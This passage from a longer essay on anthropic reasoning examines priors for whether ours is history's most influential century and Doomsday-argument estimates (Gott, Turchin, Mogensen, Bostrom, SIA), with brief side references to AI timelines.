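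Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence of about 10,000 to 1. MacAskill doubts that we have more than 100 to 1, which would raise it only to about 1 in 1,000. He argues that people in at least one of the past hundred centuries would also have had good reasons to think their own time decisive. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin in the third century BC that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In the earlier post, MacAskill's own estimate is between 0.1% and 1%, though he calls these numbers made up and unstable.

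He also thinks the conclusion that we live at the most influential time should make us suspicious of our reasoning. If we dealt a whole pack of cards in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled it. Likewise, when an argument puts us at the most important moment in billions of years, a mistake in the argument is a more likely explanation than coincidence.

MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument on the other side. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Holden Karnofsky makes the same point in his *most important century* essays. Rapid growth can therefore occupy only a tiny part of a long history, and we live in that part. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is a time of rapid growth, there should be at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000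 years. Divided evenly among a hundred centuries, that is 0.1% for ours. Growth raises our century's chance a great deal, but it is not a reason to favour this century over any of the next fifty.

### Ord's declining prior

Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument depends mostly on its uniform prior, and that this is the wrong prior. Human extinction and a permanent takeover by one set of values can each happen only once. If such an event comes early, it can't also come late, so early centuries should get more of the probability. Ord also objected to choosing an arbitrary end date and spreading the probability evenly up to it.

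Ord uses Laplace's rule, the starting point for Davidson's model. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of one this century. Ord slightly prefers a variant that gives 1 in 4,002. He then argues for counting people instead of centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which makes the chance about 5%, or 2.5% with the variant.

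The next table compares the two priors for an event that can happen only once, counting in centuries.

| When the event happens | Uniform over a million centuries | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 10 centuries | 0.001% | 91% |
| In the first 2,000 centuries | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| In century 2,001, as judged at the very beginning | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4 million |
| In century 2,001, if it has not happened before | 1 in 998,000 | 1 in 2,002 |

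Judged from the beginning, Ord's prior gives our century a lower probability of containing the event than MacAskill's does. It gives a higher probability now only because it made the event likely to happen long ago, and we have learned that it didn't. When a reader asked about this, Ord agreed that it was a problem for his prior and not for MacAskill's. His prior gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of reaching the present without the event, which he thought counted against the prior without quite ruling it out.

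Ord had suggested that people who can't decide between the priors should mix them, and that any reasonable mixture would give our century a substantial chance. That is true if we average the two bottom figures, which gives about 1 in 4,000. But if we start with equal weight on both priors and then adjust the weights for 2,000 uneventful centuries, as Davidson adjusts his for the failure to build AGI, Ord's prior ends up with very little weight and the mixture gives about 1 in 800,000. Ord conceded that this might be the better way to mix them, and that it would reduce or remove the effect he had claimed.

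He would have done better to stress his own choice of unit here. Suppose one trial is as many lives as there are people alive today. There have been about twenty such trials, so Laplace's rule gave about a 5% chance of getting this far, which is not low enough to count heavily against the rule. If the rule starts with the same weight as a uniform prior over a million trials, and the mixture is adjusted in the same way, the chance for the next trial is about 0.2%. That is more than a thousand times the result from counting centuries, and it is within the range that MacAskill reached by a different method.

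One of MacAskill's objections to Ord was that Laplace's rule would give a different result for every start date, from the information age back to the first mammals. Ord replied that counting people removes most of this problem. This works for start dates before farming, as it does when counting births, but not for a start date in the information age.

Another objection is that the rule fails for superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to believe there was a 50% chance that nobody would ever be stronger, even knowing that billions of people were to come. If there will be three people in all, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential.

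Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty when the total population is known. He uses it for events that can happen only once. MacAskill is asking whether ours is the most influential of all centuries, which some century must be, while Ord is asking whether an event such as extinction, which may never happen, will happen this century. Ord's is the closer model for predicting when AGI will arrive, since the first AGI can also arrive only once. In his published chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring and says that reasons for favouring early people belong in the evidence, not in the prior.

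### What MacAskill's prior leaves out

Ord also objected that MacAskill's method makes extinction in the next century look almost impossible. MacAskill's prior that this century is the most influential of those left is tiny because it assumes a long future. If humanity were about to end, it would not be surprising for this century to be the most influential one left.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen puts this complaint mathematically in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He points out that the right prior is the average of 1/N over the possible numbers N of people to come, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting ours. The average is about 900,000 centuries, and dividing 1 by it gives a chance of about 1 in 900,000 that ours is the most influential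 of those remaining. The correct figure is just over 10%, because ours is certain to be the most influential if it is the only one.

MacAskill had already corrected his post in March 2020, explaining that he meant the chance of both living at the most influential time and having an enormous future ahead. In examples like Mogensen's, this combined claim has a probability of about one in a million. But that low probability is not evidence against a catastrophe this century, and Mogensen argues that the combined claim is not what people usually mean when they call our time the most influential. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who called our time the hinge of history, thought it critical because our survival is in doubt.

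MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on the low prior. He argues that people have become more influential over time because they know more, so he expects later people to be more influential than we are. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms, and could not have known how to help the distant future. Mogensen replies that this argument implies we are the most influential generation so far, which MacAskill's own principle would have made very unlikely before considering the evidence. MacAskill can answer that the evidence is strong, but that would mean the evidence of growing knowledge and technology has already overcome one low prior of this type.

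### "Doomsday rings twice"

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, argues that if we do seem unusually influential, a short future would make that least surprising. He assumes that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, the period when a species has become able to destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. He calls a person important if the most consequential action open to her would make a large difference to the expected value of history, whether or not she takes it.

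Suppose there will be 100 billion humans if we die out in the time of perils and 100 trillion if we survive it. In either case, the 10 billion people who live through it are the most important. Under SSA, a random human has a 10% chance of being one of them if the total is small and a 0.01% chance if it is large. Finding ourselves among them favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Someone who had given extinction a 5% chance should raise it to 98%, the same shift as in Bostrom's example with birth order. The exact totals make little difference. Harris calculates in *Summary* that the result would be 96% if the smaller total were 200 billion.

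The argument needs a reference class that includes the people who would live after the time of perils. If the class contains only people living through it, all of them are important under either hypothesis and the odds don't change. Bostrom rejects the older Doomsday argument for depending on such choices. Mogensen knows this, but replies that everyone who reasons from frequencies has to choose a class. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the problem is peculiar to Doomsday arguments, but it is less help in choosing this class, because nobody can check how well it predicts the way an insurer can check classes against accidents.

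Mogensen thinks the older argument has a different flaw, which his own avoids. Suppose you know only that you are here now, and that one person occupies this spot whether the human total is small or large. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be that person if the total is small. Adding SIA cancels that factor, as it does with the urns. Learning your place in the order of births then adds nothing, because you already knew that your spot would be occupied even if the total were small, and therefore that you must be among the first 100 billion people.

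Mogensen argues that you could not have worked out your importance from being here now. Your importance is therefore new evidence, and it shifts the odds by another factor of a thousand. SIA can't cancel this shift, because we have already used it to cancel the first one.

The numbers in his example don't support this last step. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10% whether the total is small or large, since they are the same 10 billion people in both cases. Learning that you are important therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. If Mogensen denied that you know you are among the first 100 billion, he would lose his objection to the older argument. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA does get a thousandfold shift from being important, but it is the same shift they would have got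 from their birth order, so they can't count it twice.

Mogensen looks for a way to avoid the gloomy conclusion for those who still find the argument persuasive. We might be ordinary if the danger never passes, because later people would face it too. But this does little to avoid the gloomy conclusion, since a constant 15% risk of extinction each century would give humanity less than an even chance of surviving 450 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 3,000.

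The other option is to conclude that we are not important after all. We may be living through the time of perils but have no power to change the outcome. Mogensen leans towards this answer, though he says he doesn't know. It would lower our estimate of how much anyone can do about the danger from new technology, including AI, but not our estimate of the danger itself.

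## Estimates based on the people who discuss the Doomsday argument

Mogensen's argument needs a wide reference class. Alexey Turchin, who in 2015 had used the age of AI research to estimate when AI would arrive, later proposed a class that leaves out nearly everyone. In his 2018 draft *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, he reasons as if he were a random member of the group of people who know and think about the Doomsday argument. He found an even chance that this group would end by 2043.

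### Who can ask the question

Turchin first considers a reference class of all animals. If you could have been any animal from the past few hundred million years, you should expect animals to last for hundreds of millions more, which is not alarming. But other animals can't think about the Doomsday argument, so Turchin concludes that someone who is thinking about it could not have been one of them. Most humans have never thought about it either, so he narrows the reference class to either people who can follow the argument or people who already think about it. He calls the difference "rather symbolic", because he expects anyone who fully understands the argument to start thinking about it.

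The estimate depends on whether the reference class is people who could follow the Doomsday argument or people who actually think about it. Mathematicians have been able to follow it at least since Laplace worked on probability around 1800, so applying Gott's rule in 2018 gives that class a median end of about 2236. People who actually think about the argument became numerous only after Gott published in 1993. That class was 25 years old in 2018, so its median end is 2043. Turchin found it interesting that many forecasts of the end of the world, or of a singularity in which technology transforms it, fall between 2030 and 2050.

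This resemblance depends on when he did the calculation. With a 1993 start, the median is 2007 if calculated in 2000 and 2059 if calculated in 2026. Only calculations made from 2012 to 2021 give a median between 2030 and 2050.

The start date is also open to argument. Turchin counts Carter as the first member of the class, from 1973, when Carter was working on the anthropic principle, the idea that what we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. Carter (2022) recalls first presenting the Doomsday argument, without publishing it, at a meeting in Cambridge when he was 40, which would be about 1982. Other accounts give 1983.

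| Start of the class | Median end, as of 2018 | Median end, as of 2026 | Chance of an end by 2050, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1800, Laplace | 2236 | 2252 | 10% |
| 1973, Carter's early work | 2063 | 2079 | 31% |
| 1983, Carter's lecture | 2053 | 2069 | 36% |
| 1993, Gott's paper | 2043 | 2059 | 42% |
| 2000, wider popularity | 2036 | 2052 | 48% |

### Counting searches and articles

Turchin also tried counting people instead of years. In *Could declining interest to the Doomsday Argument explain the Doomsday Argument?*, he says he had expected the number of people who know the argument to double every five to ten years. Most members of this reference class would then have joined it recently, and the end would come around 2030, which matched his expectations about dangerous AI.

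He looked for this growth and didn't find it. Google searches for the Doomsday argument fell by more than half between 2008 and 2017, and views of its Wikipedia page roughly halved between 2015 and 2018. Scholars published between 14 and 24 articles about it in every six-year period from 1989 to 2018, with the most in 2001–2006. Only passing mentions kept rising, from 30 in the first period to 160 in the last.

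Turchin then decided that scholars were a better reference class for him than the public, because he was writing about the argument himself. He estimated that there were about 100 articles so far, which gives an even chance that there will never be more than 200. At the current rate, the next 100 would take until 2049. He also gives a 95% chance that the total will stay below 1,000, but Gott's rule gives 90%. The 95% limit is 2,000 articles, which would take about 570 years to reach instead of his 270. If we count mentions instead of articles, there have been 480, and at the latest rate the next 480 would take until 2036.

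Counting people, like counting births, makes the estimate less sensitive to the choice of start. Few people knew the argument before 1993, so it hardly matters whether we start with Carter or with Gott. But we have to choose whether to count searchers, authors or everyone who has mentioned the argument, and those groups have grown at different rates.

### What would end the class

The class could end in a doomsday that kills everyone, but it could also end because someone refutes the argument so clearly that nobody takes it up again, or because people lose interest. Turchin writes in his abstract that this version of the argument predicts a high probability of human extinction in the 21st century. Later in the draft he says, more carefully, that for each reference class the argument predicts only the end of that class. A class of people who know the argument might end when the argument's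 Wikipedia article includes a well-known refutation.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) supports treating classes separately in this way, since one person can estimate the total number of *Homo sapiens* and, in an overlapping calculation, the total number of members of the genus *Homo*. But even with separate calculations, the end of the discussion doesn't imply the end of the species. If the class of people who discuss the Doomsday argument began in 1993, then in 2026 it has a 50% chance of ending within 33 years. Over the same period, Gott's rule gives a 3.6% chance that human births will end if we count births, and a 0.02% chance that the species will end if we count years. Someone who accepts both the 50% and the 3.6% must therefore attribute at least 46 of the 50 percentage points to the argument being refuted, people losing interest or a disaster that humanity survives.

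Turchin's own estimate leaves a real possibility that the Doomsday argument will be refuted. He counts eight authors who support some form of the argument and eleven who oppose it, and from this he estimates a 42% chance that it is valid. Weighting the authors by how often other researchers cite them raises the estimate to 74%. He settles on roughly even odds that the argument is valid.

Turchin still thinks that catastrophe is the most likely ending, but he bases this on a separate argument by Katja Grace. We see no civilisations spreading through space, so something must usually prevent them from arising or from lasting. SIA favours the possibility that many reach our stage and fail later, because there would then be more observers like us. Grace's argument does not depend on counting the people who discuss the Doomsday argument. It also relies on SIA, which would normally cancel the shift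 that estimates from Turchin's class depend on, although he thinks that the shift returns if every possible observer exists somewhere.

In a discussion under his post *Each reference class has its own end*, Turchin gives another reason to expect a disaster. If humanity lasted for billions of years, a few people in every millennium would still believe the Doomsday argument even after it was refuted. Ten believers per millennium would add up to ten million in a billion years, compared with the roughly 10,000 people who he thinks know the argument now. It would therefore still be surprising to find ourselves among the first.

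This reply conflicts with his draft, which excludes later people who know the argument only as history and are not surprised to have lived early. If an occasional believer is enough to continue the class, Turchin can't also say that refuting the argument might end it. A commenter on the post drew the opposite lesson from a long future, arguing that if most intelligent species last a billion years but give up SSA early on, most of those who use it to predict an early doom will be wrong.

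### Gwern Branwen's parody

*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody by the essayist Gwern Branwen, counts 44 mentions of the Doomsday argument on LessWrong in the 16 years since the forum began in 2009. Gott's rule gives a median of 44 more mentions, which would take until 2041 at 2.75 a year. The 95% range is one to 1,716 more mentions, which puts the last one between late 2025 and 2649. Branwen jokingly concludes that AI timelines are long and we can relax.

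Branwen then notes that Turchin's date of 2043 is surprisingly close to his own, which he attributes to "divine benevolence". The dates are close only because the two men calculated them in different years. In 2018, when Turchin wrote, LessWrong was nine years old, so using it would have given 2027. Turchin's class would have given 2057 in 2025, when Branwen wrote. If both medians are calculated in the same year, they are always sixteen years apart.

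Someone who wants a date around 2040 can find a class whose age produces it, because there are so many websites, journals and movements to choose from. The agreement between that date and other forecasts then adds no evidence, because the person would not have mentioned a class that gave 2300. Turchin may not have searched this way, and he reports that his data on public interest surprised him. But he had several classes available, and he remarked on the one that matched the forecasts he already found plausible.

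Branwen also quotes a LessWrong user called Robo, who had thought about the Doomsday argument more than once a day for fifteen years. Robo concluded that anyone who finds themselves thinking about it has a decent chance of being Robo. If we count thoughts instead of people, a few enthusiasts make up much of the class, and its end may depend on when they lose interest.

### Applying the argument to itself

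In *Nature* in 1997, P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne applied the Doomsday argument to itself. The argument has an age, just as the human species does. If we observe it at a random moment of its existence, it probably won't last much longer. They estimated a 95% chance that someone would refute it before 2500.

With a 1993 start, the argument now has a 6% chance (33/533) of surviving another 500 years. Gott's rule gives humanity a 0.25% chance of ending in that time. If the two are independent, people have about a 94% chance of outliving the argument. Landsberg and Dewynne saw a paradox here. If the Copernican rule applies to theories, its own forecast of human extinction will probably be discredited long before it can come true. Otherwise, its defenders need to explain why it applies to species but not to theories.

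The paradox depends on what "refuted" means. If we were 95% sure that better-informed people would one day show the argument to be wrong, we should already doubt it. But we can't infer from an idea's age whether people will drop it for a good reason. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so by the same rule, a mathematician in 1997 would have been 95% sure that people would abandon it by 2035. It would have been better to check the proof, and we can likewise examine the Doomsday argument's premises instead of its age.

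Landsberg and Dewynne replied that the argument is a physical theory, and that experience shows all such theories to be approximations that someone eventually refutes. That may be true, but it is a generalisation from many past theories and would apply even if we didn't know how old this one was. Their rebuttal is also younger than Gott's paper, so the Copernican rule gives it an earlier median end, 2055 instead of 2059.

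Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, also called Gott's reasoning self-refuting. By January 2005 Monton had changed his mind, and he wrote in a note on the paper's archive page that Gott was mostly right. By then he and Kierland had written their defence of Gott.

### The first member

Turchin's class would have given Carter a misleadingly short estimate. A week after he thought of the Doomsday argument, Gott's rule would have given an even chance that nobody would be thinking about it within another week. Turchin repeats a rumour that Carter kept quiet about the argument because he realised he was the first member of the class and felt that this put the world in danger. Turchin also gives a more ordinary reason, that Carter had just introduced the anthropic principle and thought a second strange idea would harm its reception.

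Turchin says that Carter's position was not random, because Carter discovered the argument. A discoverer, like a wedding guest, is bound to be there at the beginning. Branwen similarly says that if someone responded to his parody by forecasting how long people will go on mentioning it, the forecast would be invalid because his post had prompted it.

It is hard to confine this exception to Carter, because later readers also joined the discussion because of the stage the idea had reached. Many people who learned of the argument in the 1990s did so because Gott and Leslie had just published it. Turchin began reading about it in 2006, and he credits the internet and LessWrong with making his generation of readers much larger than the first.

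He suggests that only the moment when someone discovers the idea counts as random, because the others all follow the discovery. For him that would be 2006, when the class was 13 years old and the median estimate for its end was 2019. But by 2018 he also knew that the class had survived another twelve years. If he updates the earlier forecast on that, he gets 2043 again, as with the geyser. Choosing the earlier moment therefore doesn't change the estimate, and it doesn't settle whether that moment was random.

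Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, treats early users differently. A Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have reached a false conclusion, but Bostrom doesn't count this against it, because 90% of all humans will be right if each guesses that they are not in the first tenth. On this view, Carter was as entitled to use the argument as anyone, and was one of the few who were bound to be wrong. This fits SSA better, because SSA has no exception for discoverers. It also means that Turchin can't dismiss Carter's case as a misuse of the class.

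### For and against the class

The reason to use this class is that only people who know the Doomsday argument can apply it. *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument*, a LessWrong post, asks why we should prefer this class to Mormons or skateboarders, and objects that if the argument goes out of fashion, it will have predicted only the end of its own discussion. On the first point, Turchin argues that a Mormon can go through life without asking how long Mormons will last, whereas everyone in his class has come across the question. He adds that we can still forecast the future of mammals by observing them from outside, as Gott did with the Berlin Wall.

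But this reason for narrowing the class doesn't determine how far to narrow it. Someone in 2400 who knows the argument won't be reasoning from our evidence in 2026, so they couldn't make this inference either. If we exclude everyone whose evidence differs from ours, by Neal's result SSA no longer shifts the odds, because everyone left in the class has the same evidence. Turchin goes one step further and considers the smaller class of people who believe that his class is the right one. He had that idea in 2007, so in 2018 the median estimate for the end of this smaller class was 2029. He sees no need for further steps, because anyone who takes the first one can foresee the rest, but that is not a reason to prefer the larger class.

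Bostrom had already discussed a reference class of this kind. The computer scientists Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver imagined numbering the minutes of your life from the first one in which you knew that the Doomsday argument could be applied to your lifespan. They claimed that you should then expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replies that they never justify limiting the class to moments when you are aware of the argument. He adds that death in the next half-hour starts out so improbable that even a large increase in its probability would leave it very unlikely. His second point also applies to Turchin's estimate of 2043, since we have some idea how long philosophical puzzles last. People still argue about Zeno's paradoxes, for example, after more than two thousand years.

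The class's recent start is the more serious problem. Simpson's warning about counting from recent landmarks applies here, because a class defined by a current idea about humanity's future will nearly always be young. In 1820, a reader of Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population could have argued that only people who knew Malthus could ask whether humanity would outgrow its food supply. That class was 22 years old, so it had an even chance of ending by 1842 under Gott's rule, but people still read Malthus today.

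## Proposed rules for choosing the reference class

Turchin's class of people who discuss the Doomsday argument could end long before humanity does, so a forecast based on it need not conflict with one based on human births. Forecasts are harder to reconcile when their classes must end together. Several writers have proposed rules that would either select one class or make the choice unnecessary.

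### Many classes with one end

Simpson sees no problem with belonging to many reference classes at once. He compares this to latitude. He was born at about 56° north and could count himself among all humans, Europeans, Britons, Scots or the babies born in his hospital. Each class gives an estimate of how many of its own members were born north of him, so the estimates describe different groups.

However, the Britons north of Simpson and the Scots north of him are the same people, because everyone in Great Britain who lives north of 56° lives in Scotland. Roughly 65 million people in Great Britain live south of that line, about 3.5 million of them in Scotland, and about 2 million live north of it. Gott's rule gives a 7% chance that at most 5 million people in Britain live further north than Simpson if he counts himself as a Briton, and a 59% chance if he counts himself as a Scot.

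Simpson needs one probability for one number, and he can't use success rates in two different groups to decide which probability to use. He could argue that both methods are sound, since 95% of Britons and 95% of Scots would get a correct 95% range, and the true number falls inside both of his own ranges. But he would still have to choose between them, as with Gott's rule, which gave one probability for the end of the Queen's reign and another for the end of her life.

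Simpson's warning about recent landmarks is a good reason to reject a class that begins with nuclear weapons or with Gott's paper. (His example of a future landmark that we can't see is the arrival of strong AI.) But a wider class won't necessarily do better. For Simpson, the Scottish border is a nearby landmark, and counting from it gives the better estimate.

Older reference classes can also give conflicting estimates. Our species and our genus will end together unless another species of *Homo* succeeds us, yet counting births gave the species a 10% chance of ending within a century and the genus as little as 5%. Counting moments of life gave the species a 29% chance. None of these figures depends on a recent landmark, and the latitude analogy gives no reason to prefer births to moments.

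Accepting many classes gives odd results even when the classes can end separately. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a haemophiliac who counts the haemophiliacs born before her. She thinks gene therapy might remove the condition from the population long before humanity dies out. Her place among haemophiliacs would be less surprising if that happened soon, so by this reasoning she should think an early cure more likely. Bostrom doubts that having haemophilia gives her any special reason to expect one.

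### Adjusting the prior

Leslie allows a narrow reference class as long as we adjust the prior to match, an idea he credits to Carter. He tests it on the class of everyone born in the week of your birth or later. You are among the first members of this class, which seems to suggest that humanity was about to end when you were born. Leslie replies that an end in that particular week was so improbable beforehand that it remains improbable even after we take your position in the class into account.

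The arithmetic supports him. A century contains about 5,200 weeks, so your early place makes an end in that first week 5,200 times more likely relative to a future lasting another century. An initial chance of one in a billion would rise to about 1 in 190,000.

Bostrom's counterexample uses a less extreme prior. He supposes that people who know that Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and that our ordinary evidence gives a 25% chance of this happening before 2100. For a calculation, we can assume that humanity ends in either 2100 or 3026, that 3 billion people have learned about Watson and Crick so far, that 60 million more learn about them each year, and that births continue at 132 million a year.

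| | End in 2100 | End in 3026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 25% | 75% |
| Humans in all | 127 billion | 250 billion |
| Probability afterwards, if the class is humans | 40% | 60% |
| People who know about Watson and Crick in all | 7.4 billion | 63 billion |
| Probability afterwards, if the class is those people | 74% | 26% |

The same prior gives two different probabilities for the same event, depending on the reference class. We could get 40% from the narrower class by starting with a prior of 7% instead of 25%, but Bostrom objects that a number chosen to produce that result doesn't reflect anyone's prior belief.

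Leslie's adjustment can be justified, and using the narrow class does no harm, if we begin with the wider class and treat membership of the narrow one as evidence. People who know about Watson and Crick make up 6% of all humans if the end comes in 2100, and 25% if it comes in 3026. Learning that you are one of them therefore favours the longer future by about 4.3 to 1, which lowers the chance of an end in 2100 from 25% to 7%. Your early place among them then raises that chance to 40%.

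However, the 40% figure depends on starting with all humans. The same procedure would give a different answer if we started with the genus *Homo* or with all observers anywhere. The adjustment removes the conflict between a class and its subclasses, but we still have to choose the widest class.

Leslie also suggested that the choice of reference class might not matter much, at least for our chances over the next few centuries. He expected those centuries to be crowded if no disaster came, and thought it unlikely that people would have machines they wanted to call human by then. Bostrom answered in 2002 that many specialists expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie's argument is even weaker for a forecast about AI, because the forecast is trying to estimate when such machines will arrive.

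### Classes made of moments

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of his book, Bostrom replaces observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. He proposes reasoning as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from its reference class. Under this rule, a man with amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should think it 2/3 likely that he is in the first.

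Different moments in one person's life can have different reference classes. Bostrom illustrates this with a longer version of his coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates that man and another with a white beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on in front of a mirror. When the lights come on, a man sees that his beard is black and has to estimate the probability that the coin landed heads.

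If all the moments share a class, and we count each hour as one moment, then half the moments involve seeing a black beard if the coin landed tails, and a quarter do if it landed heads. The chance of heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is a small version of the Doomsday argument, since the man would exist in either case and comes to favour the outcome with fewer people. But if the class contains only moments of seeing a black beard, all its members have the same evidence whichever way the coin landed, and the chance of heads stays at 1/2.

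Bostrom had previously defended 1/3. In the dark, the man should think that if his beard is black, heads has a probability of 1/3, so it seemed that he should adopt that figure when he sees that it is black. Bostrom now points out that in the light the man learns the colour of his beard but also loses a piece of information, because "I am now in the dark" is no longer true. Bostrom claims that this permits the man to change his reference class, but doesn't claim that it requires him to.

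Bostrom rejects the widest reference class because of cases such as Adam and Eve. If Eve conceives, the couple will have billions of descendants. If all of them belong to the class, Adam and Eve would be extraordinarily early members, so they could be almost certain that Eve won't conceive. Leslie is willing to accept such results. Bostrom isn't, although he doesn't think rejecting them is the only rational choice.

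The narrowest class contains only moments you couldn't tell apart from your own, and Bostrom rejects it too. Suppose there are three rooms, each with one occupant. Under one theory, two of the occupants have black beards, while under a second, only one does. If you have a black beard, you should favour the first theory by 2 to 1. With the narrowest class, you would learn nothing from your beard, because everyone in the class has a black beard whichever theory is true.

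The same fault would stop cosmologists from using measurements to test their theories. In a large enough universe, a few observers will get almost any given value by mistake when they measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. If your reference class contains only people who measured 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, then your measurement can't favour a theory that predicts 2.7 over one that predicts 3.1, since some people will measure 2.7 under either theory.

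Bostrom allows different choices between these limits. In his example of 200 billion or 200 trillion humans, the chance of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98% if our class includes everyone who will ever live. It stays at 5% if the class includes only people in roughly our situation, even if some of them have made different measurements. Both classes avoid the problem with cosmology. Bostrom concludes that the Doomsday argument is inconclusive, because we are free to reject the class it requires.

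Bostrom expects some subjectivity to remain, as it does in the choice of priors. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world. Bostrom considers reducing the subjectivity by choosing the rule that makes the largest expected share of its users right, but points out that calculating this share requires probabilities that depend on the rule. Allowing several classes is therefore a reasonable response to the lack of a decisive argument, but it lets the same person with the same evidence give an estimate of either 5% or 98%.

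### How SIA cancels the shift

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives only one answer. Let P(N) be the prior probability that there will be N humans in all. SIA multiplies this by N. Learning that you are the r-th human then multiplies it by 1/N, as long as N is at least r. The product is

P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N),

so nothing has changed except that totals below r are now impossible. In Bostrom's example, odds of 5 to 95 become 5 to 95,000 when you consider your existence, and return to 5 to 95 when you consider your birth rank.

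Under Neal's general result, the choice of reference class also doesn't affect the estimate. In Bostrom's DNA example, the chance of an end in 2100 is 25% whether we count all humans or only those who know about Watson and Crick.

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković trace this reply to the philosopher Dennis Dieks in 1992. They credit Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the cancellation is exact, and say that Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found this independently. The physicist Ken Olum then defended SIA against its critics.

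With SIA, our estimate of humanity's remaining time is the one we would make from ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids. This is a problem for Gott's rule, which doesn't use such evidence. If we start from his vague prior, proportional to 1/N, the probabilities after applying SIA are still proportional to 1/N for all totals above our own rank. The sum of 1/N over those totals is infinite, so we need to set a maximum to get a forecast. The chance of an end within a century is about 0.5% if at most 10²⁰ people can ever live, and about 0.05% if the maximum is 10¹⁰⁰.

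Simpson objects to the first step of this calculation. With a maximum of 10¹⁰⁰, SIA implies we should be 99% sure that the total is above 10⁹⁸ before we know our rank, which he calls pathological. That belief is certainly strange, but the vague prior is partly responsible, because under it a total on the scale of 10⁹⁸ people is no less plausible than one on the scale of 10¹².

He also argues that his own Doomsday forecast survives SIA. Suppose urns represent civilisations and balls represent observers. A million numbered balls fill urns of equal size, and the numbering starts again in each urn. If each urn holds 20 balls, there are 50,000 balls numbered 20. If each holds 1,000, there are 1,000 such balls. Drawing a ball numbered 20 therefore favours 20-ball urns over 1,000-ball urns by 50 to 1. SIA can't cancel this result, because the total number of observers is a million in both cases.

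But the totals are equal only because there are fifty times as many small urns. If there are 1,000 urns in either case, both possibilities contain 1,000 balls numbered 20, and SIA brings the odds back to even. Simpson's forecast thus requires the number of civilisations to be inversely proportional to how long they last. The number of planets where civilisations arise probably doesn't depend on how long the civilisations last, so a fixed number of urns seems the better model.

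### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have two theories left that are equally plausible on ordinary grounds, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the one with more observers a trillion times as likely.

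Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started with equal probabilities, but suggests they shouldn't. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, which suggests you give him less than a 10% chance of paying. If he offers ten million dollars, you will still refuse, so you must now give him less than one chance in ten million. Perhaps we should likewise reduce our credence in a theory in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the factor of a trillion by which the philosopher favors the larger universe.

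Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. Cosmologists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, but they don't penalize a theory for implying a lot of space or matter. In a second version of the story, the two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. A penalty for size makes no difference here, and the philosopher again claims odds of a trillion to one.

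This time he bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 and loses. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but that is far more than one in a trillion, so he still thinks he is almost certainly right and bets again.

The philosopher looks foolish partly because the story is written so that he loses his bet. If a coin toss decided which theory was true in each of many universes, nearly all the philosophers making his bet would live in the crowded universes and win, though we have no evidence that those universes exist. Neal defends the SIA answer when theories differ in the density of observers, the case Bostrom and Ćirković thought most damaging. When theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the story supports no clear conclusion.

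Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, considers both sides presumptuous. It seems absurd to begin by thinking a galactic future 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, then consider the two equally likely after learning the date. But the Doomsday argument produces odds just as extreme in the other direction. If we discovered a society spread across a galaxy, someone who reasoned from SSA would have to conclude that scientists had faked the evidence, even if the prior chance of fraud was one in a billion. The philosopher's confidence is therefore a reason to distrust SIA, but not to prefer SSA with a wide class.

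### Using everything you remember

Neal's method uses no reference class but gives the same answers as SIA. He proposes using all the evidence you have, down to the smallest memory, except the fact that the memories are yours. Your evidence is then that somebody with exactly these memories exists. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning, because it leaves out "indexical" information, which we express with words such as "I" and "now".

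To apply the method to the Doomsday argument, suppose each person now alive had some minute chance ε of having exactly your memories. With 8.2 billion people alive, the chance that someone has them is about 8.2 billion times ε. That chance is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, because people in later centuries won't have your memories of this one. The evidence therefore doesn't favour either total, and Bostrom's 5% doesn't change.

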